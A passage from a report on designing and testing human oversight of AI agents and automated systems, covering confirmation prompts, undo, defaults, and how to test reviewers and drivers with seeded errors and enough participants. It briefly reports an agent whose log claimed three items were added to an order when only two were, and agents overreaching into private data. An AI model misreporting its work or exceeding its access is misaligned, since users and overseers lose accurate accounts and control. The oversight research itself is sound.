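Each question should state the action's effect in plain words. Most people can judge "Permanently delete 214 emails, including 12 from your bank", but not a line of code. Yan gave all participants plain descriptions of the data, recipient or amount involved, and they refused far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the wording was the cause.

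Where possible, the summary of what the agent has done should come from the service that carries out the action, not the agent. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent's log showed three items added to a food order. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. A summary taken from the basket would have shown the correct number. The agent should also list anything it assumed, such as a price it couldn't find.

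Defaults should protect people who never change them. In Yan's experiment, a rule of "never" for private information would have blocked every overreach into that information without stopping any necessary work, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A designer could block access to bank records and private messages until a task clearly needs them, then end the access when the task is over. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept its permission to use a folder whenever the user returned to an old session, and that users couldn't revoke it within the app. If an agent asks to do something irreversible and the user doesn't respond, it should also treat that as a refusal.

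Undo helps people who realise too late that they should have refused an action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows them. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown to cancel reversible actions. A countdown alone would suit quick users better than slow ones, so undo has to remain available afterwards.

Suppose an agent tries to delete 100 files that the user needs. A prompt that catches 14 per cent of the mistakes leaves 86 files lost. A recycle bin from which the user recovers 70 per cent leaves 30 lost, and using both leaves about 26 lost. These figures are illustrative. The recovery rate depends on the user noticing the loss before the bin empties, so a 30-day bin won't protect old tax records that people look for once a year.

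Some questions need to go to someone other than the user. After blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode returns to asking the user. That may suit a programmer, but an untrained user would have to judge the actions that the automated reviewer flagged as most suspicious. At work, these questions could go to a named colleague who understands the task and has the authority and time to stop the agent. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent or withdraw its access.

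People using an agent at home may have nobody to ask for help. A bank or shop could offer its own staff to check unusual transactions, but for many tasks the safest approach is for the agent to prepare the work and leave the last, irreversible step undone. The user can then find help or drop the task. This makes the agent less useful to the people who need the most help, but a confirmation request they can't understand would do little to protect them.

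### Do protective defaults hold back experts?

Experts may reasonably object to these protections. A programmer who has to confirm every routine deletion loses time and concentration, and may turn the questions off, which removes the protection. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point told it to stop asking about at least some commands.

Much of the objection that protective defaults slow experts down is about frequent prompts. Automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who use it complete about 25 per cent more code changes. These customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that every protective default slows experts down. Undo also does little to slow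 them down.

Automated review also has limits. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says automated review does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. That advice is consistent with its testers' poor results if the reviewer knows the system and has only a few important changes to read.

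Experts should be able to give an agent more freedom for work they understand. The permission should expire and cover only one kind of task, because someone with 750 programming sessions may know nothing about the tax return they hand to the agent next. A short test of finding known errors in that kind of work would be a better basis for permission than the number of sessions. However experienced the user is, a second competent person should approve any action that could harm other people, such as deleting a shared database.

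## Testing whether the arrangement works for the least able

An acceptance test decides whether an arrangement is good enough to go into use. The designer first states how often it may fail and for whom, then recruits people likely to find the job hard and tests them under realistic conditions. The designer has to keep measuring after launch, because software updates, new staff and habit can all undo a good result. Few experiments on overseers can serve as acceptance tests, because most compare averages between groups, and a sample big enough for that is usually much too small to show that failures are rare.

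### Deciding what counts as a failure

The designer has to define failure before seeing any results, because the same performance can look good or bad depending on the measure. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies and listed ten endpoints for takeover time. Some experimenters stopped timing when the steering wheel had turned a quarter of a degree, while others waited for 10 degrees. A carmaker that chose its endpoint after the test could make the same drivers look quick or slow.

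Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a test should define failure as something that can lead to harm. In a takeover, a driver fails by not finishing the manoeuvre within the time budget. The designer should count late responses separately from crashes, because if the car stops safely whenever a driver is late, there may be no crashes even in a group of drivers who are nearly always late. A test of AI review needs separate limits for missed errors and for correct outputs wrongly changed, or a reviewer who rejects everything will pass.

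The measures also have to cover the ways each group tends to fail. A test of older drivers, for example, needs traffic behind them, or it will miss the danger of hard braking. A test of novices should record how far they stray from their lane, and a test of people supervising AI agents should measure whether they recognise a wrong result. Everyone should be tested on all the measures and held to the same limits, because different limits for each group could excuse the failures the test was meant to find.

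### How many people a safety claim needs

None of the 39 older drivers in Li and colleagues' experiment crashed, which is encouraging but doesn't show that crashes would be rare. If the true crash rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no crashes among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 39 people and a rate of 7.4 per cent, that chance is 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the result therefore rules out only rates above about 7 per cent, or one crash in 14 takeovers.

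To find how many people a test needs, set the chance to 5 per cent and solve for *n*:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | People needed if nobody fails | People needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Supporting a claim about one group requires testing 299 people from that group. If older drivers make up a fifth of a mixed sample of 299, there are only about 60 of them, and even if none of them fails, the failure rate among older drivers could still be nearly 5 per cent.

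A good design can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, the chance of getting through 299 people without a failure is only 22 per cent. Even with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. The designer may therefore want a larger trial that tolerates a few failures, but has to fix the number of participants and the number of failures allowed beforehand. Adding participants after each failure until the results look acceptable would give a bad design too many chances to pass.

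Measuring times instead of counting failures still requires a large sample. With 299 people, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of similar drivers are no slower than the slowest person tested. With 39 people, the designer can be equally confident of this for only about 93 per cent of drivers. To estimate the 99th percentile from a smaller sample, the designer has to assume a shape for the distribution of times.

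### Testing the same person again

Testing 300 drivers once each is more likely to reveal those who respond too late than testing 30 drivers ten times each, although both produce 300 takeovers. Suppose 3 per cent of drivers always respond too late and everyone else always responds in time. A group of 300 would almost certainly include some of the slow drivers, but a group of 30 would have a 40 per cent chance of including none, however many times each person was tested.

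If people differ less starkly, repeated tests add some information. Statisticians estimate how many separate people the tests are worth with

effective number = total tests ÷ [1 + (tests per person − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the 300 takeovers are worth about 81 separate people.

Drivers also get faster with practice, so averaging ten attempts overstates how well a new customer would do. The acceptance decision should be based on each person's first attempt.

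Testing people again, preferably on different days, helps show whether the same people keep failing. If they do, those people need more time or a different job. If failures are spread across everyone, excluding individuals won't help, and the designer has to change the arrangement.

### Recruiting people who might fail

People who volunteer for driving studies are likely to be healthier and more confident than those who don't, and some volunteers drop out because of simulator sickness, which older people are more prone to.

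A few people dropping out can change a test's conclusion. If 330 older drivers start a test, 30 feel ill and leave, and the other 300 all pass, the results from those who finished suggest a failure rate below 1 per cent. But if three of the 30 would have failed, the result would be three failures in 330, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The designer should therefore report how many people refused or withdrew, and check whether the claim still holds if some of them are counted as failures.

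It would be better to lose fewer of them. Short sessions with breaks reduce simulator sickness, and using a car on a closed track avoids the simulator altogether. Paying for transport would bring in people who no longer like driving across a city. The designer could also recruit through eye clinics or driving assessment centres, and use a short screening task to fill places with people who respond slowly, whatever their age. This sample would deliberately overrepresent slow people, so the designer should report their results separately and not use the overall failure rate to predict the rate among all customers.

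An employer with 12 reviewers has an easier task and can test all of them, including night staff and temporary workers. The number of cases each reviewer sees limits this test.

### Tests people don't expect

Participants in takeover experiments usually expect the request to take control and have practised responding to it. In a more realistic test, researchers would describe the session as a study of comfort, let the car drive for an hour and then issue a single request.

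Reviewers are also more alert when they expect errors. Baggage screeners are less likely to detect a target when targets are rare, an effect that *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes as well established. A qualifying test with a mistake in every fifth case will probably overstate how well someone does on a real caseload with a mistake in one case in 200. A test with errors at a realistic rate takes longer, but its results are more believable.

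People can agree in advance to unannounced tests without knowing when they will happen. The organisation should tell them what it records and how it will use the results, and a participant who is frightened or fails badly deserves an explanation afterwards. Nobody outside the test should bear its risk. A carmaker, for example, shouldn't issue false takeover requests on public roads, because a startled driver could swerve into someone else. Repeated false requests would also teach drivers to ignore real ones.

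### Seeded errors and the pass mark

Luck plays a large part in a short test with seeded errors. Suppose the employer plants 20 errors and requires the reviewer to catch 18. A longer test plants 100 and requires 85. These are the chances of passing, assuming that each error is equally hard and that catching one doesn't affect the next:

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Passes with 18 of 20 | Passes with 85 of 100 |
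|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 68% | 96% |
| 80% | 21% | 13% |
| 70% | 4% | Almost 0% |

The short test fails nearly all the reviewers who catch 70 per cent, but through bad luck it also fails about a third of those who catch 90 per cent, or about 16 in a team of 50. Lowering the pass mark would let more of them pass, but would also admit more weak reviewers. Retakes have the same drawback, since a reviewer who catches 80 per cent would pass the short test about half the time if allowed three attempts.

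The longer test is much fairer but slow. If a reviewer handles 100 cases a day and 2 per cent contain a seeded error, collecting 100 results takes ten weeks. Even then, a score of 80 per cent could reflect a true catch rate of anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. An employer could pool the team's results after a week to judge the arrangement as a whole, and wait for more data before judging individuals.

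The seeded errors also have to resemble the system's real ones. A test made of obvious misspellings only measures whether reviewers can spot obvious misspellings. The system's past errors that somebody caught later are a good source, though they leave out the kinds nobody has noticed yet.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have tested screeners with fake threats for decades. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if they suspect a threat. The system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image, so that the test doesn't cause them to miss a real threat.

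Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9 per cent of bags contained a false threat. The researchers wanted to know how many tests it takes before a screener's score is reliable, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. They found that it rose with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts:

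new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where *r* is the present reliability and *k* is how many times longer the test becomes. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 1.7 times as many tests, and reaching 0.9 takes almost four times as many. These are the numbers each screener needed in half a year:

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
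| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues regard a reliability of 0.7 as enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, 82 per cent of screeners had not seen enough false threats for their scores to reach 0.8. Some airports nevertheless reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

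The numbers rose because the screeners' scores did. By the end, so many people were catching over 90 per cent that the test could hardly measure the differences between them. The data don't show whether they became better at the job or learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent. An employer who reuses the same 20 seeded errors every quarter should expect the same problem much sooner.

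Screeners can sometimes recognise a false threat because the image looks unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing false threats and judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images of loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of images of bags. A screener who learns to spot these signs will score well without getting better at finding real threats.

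Airports can check this because they also send people through security with real prohibited items. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found 79 per cent of these items in 1,184 covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had nearly 50 per cent better odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that the scores reflect skill at finding real items, but screeners did better on the images than in the covert tests. A score of 90 per cent is therefore useful for comparing people or tracking change, but too high as an estimate of the share of real threats they catch.

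The airport system didn't record usable data on false alarms, so nobody could calculate the screeners' sensitivity or response bias. Other employers can avoid this gap by mixing in cases known to be correct, which would show whether a reviewer with a high catch rate can tell errors from correct cases or simply flags a lot of cases.

### Live cases or a practice system

Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a more cautious approach in its non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act (AESIA, 2025). It suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose for a doctor to catch. It says this mode should work only in a test environment, because using it on live cases could cause a real error.

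That is the right default for insulin. But reviewers using a practice system know they are being tested, so they are likely to be more careful than usual. Live seeding is reasonable where software can intercept the decision before it takes effect, as the airport system does. A benefits office could insert an invented claim that leads to no payment whether or not the reviewer approves it. It shouldn't alter a real person's claim and hope to put it right afterwards. Even invented cases take reviewers' time away from real claimants, so the office has to allow for them in reviewers' quotas.

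### Signs of trouble in use

Between seeded tests, ordinary records can help identify reviewers who may be missing errors. A high approval rate is a warning sign only if the system makes enough errors. If it errs in 2 per cent of cases, the chance that 200 cases in a row contain no error is under 2 per cent (0.98²⁰⁰), so a reviewer who approves 200 in a row has probably approved at least one error. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the same record would be unremarkable.

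Review times are more informative when compared with the work involved. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word file takes four minutes to read, and someone who regularly approves such files in 20 seconds isn't reading them. A long time is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read the file, because a reviewer can open a case and leave the desk. The employer should also compare reviewers only on cases assigned at random, since someone who handles the simplest claims will naturally be quick and seldom object.

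These figures should prompt someone to examine the cases, but they should not be used as targets, because reviewers who know that the employer wants more overrides can produce them by changing correct outputs.

Rechecking a random sample of past decisions catches errors that the figures miss. The sample has to include approvals, because that is where the missed errors are. If a reviewer decides 1,000 cases and the employer rechecks 10 per cent of them, a system that errs in 2 per cent of cases will contribute only about two errors to the sample. That can help estimate the error rate across a large team, but two errors are far too few to judge one reviewer, so rechecking doesn't replace seeding.

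Tracking performance over the course of a shift can reveal problems that a monthly average hides. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study of false threat images in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more of them after ten minutes. Their hit rate fell by 2 per cent at first and then faster as the shift went on.

A carmaker can similarly monitor takeovers by recording how often drivers respond late and how often the car has to stop by itself. It should analyze customers' first few takeovers separately, because people who find the system frightening may stop using it, which would make the later averages look better. Where privacy rules allow, it should also check whether a small number of drivers account for most of the late responses.

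### Standards and official guidance

Official guidance is beginning to recommend such measurements, though mostly without numbers. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), published for EU institutions, recommends regularly inserting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided this harms neither their performance nor the people affected. It also covers error-detection and override rates, workload quotas, checks on a sample of decision logs, and periodic tests of operators working without the system.

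The checklist is for self-assessment, not for proving compliance, and sets no minimum catch rate. It also recommends usability tests with "representative operators". This is a weakness for anyone concerned with the least able, because a random sample of ten operators has a 35 per cent chance of including nobody from the slowest tenth.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists or that staff have heard about automation bias, but neither fact shows that anyone will stop the system in time. Experiments provide that evidence, but they cost far more and need specialists, and their results may not apply to another workplace. Some questions, such as whether a decision was fair, may have no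 agreed answer to score against.

Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money but could miss the worst cases, because an organisation can confidently tick every box while its reviewers catch almost nothing. The potential harm would be a better basis for deciding when to run an experiment. A small firm using AI to sort job applications could start with a modest seeded test, which mainly needs a spreadsheet and some old cases.

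More detailed standards are being drafted. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard intended to support the AI Act, has separate clauses on testing for automation bias, the time available to react, overload and the review of oversight assignments. DIN took comments on it until 7 October, so the requirements may still change. ISO/IEC's international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

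Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat the tests. Tests at fixed intervals are easy to plan but may come months after a change that matters. An organisation should retest whenever it updates the system, alters the screen or the workload, or brings in new overseers, and it should use fresh errors each time. If the arrangement fails, the designer has to change it and test it on new participants, because the original ones have had practice.
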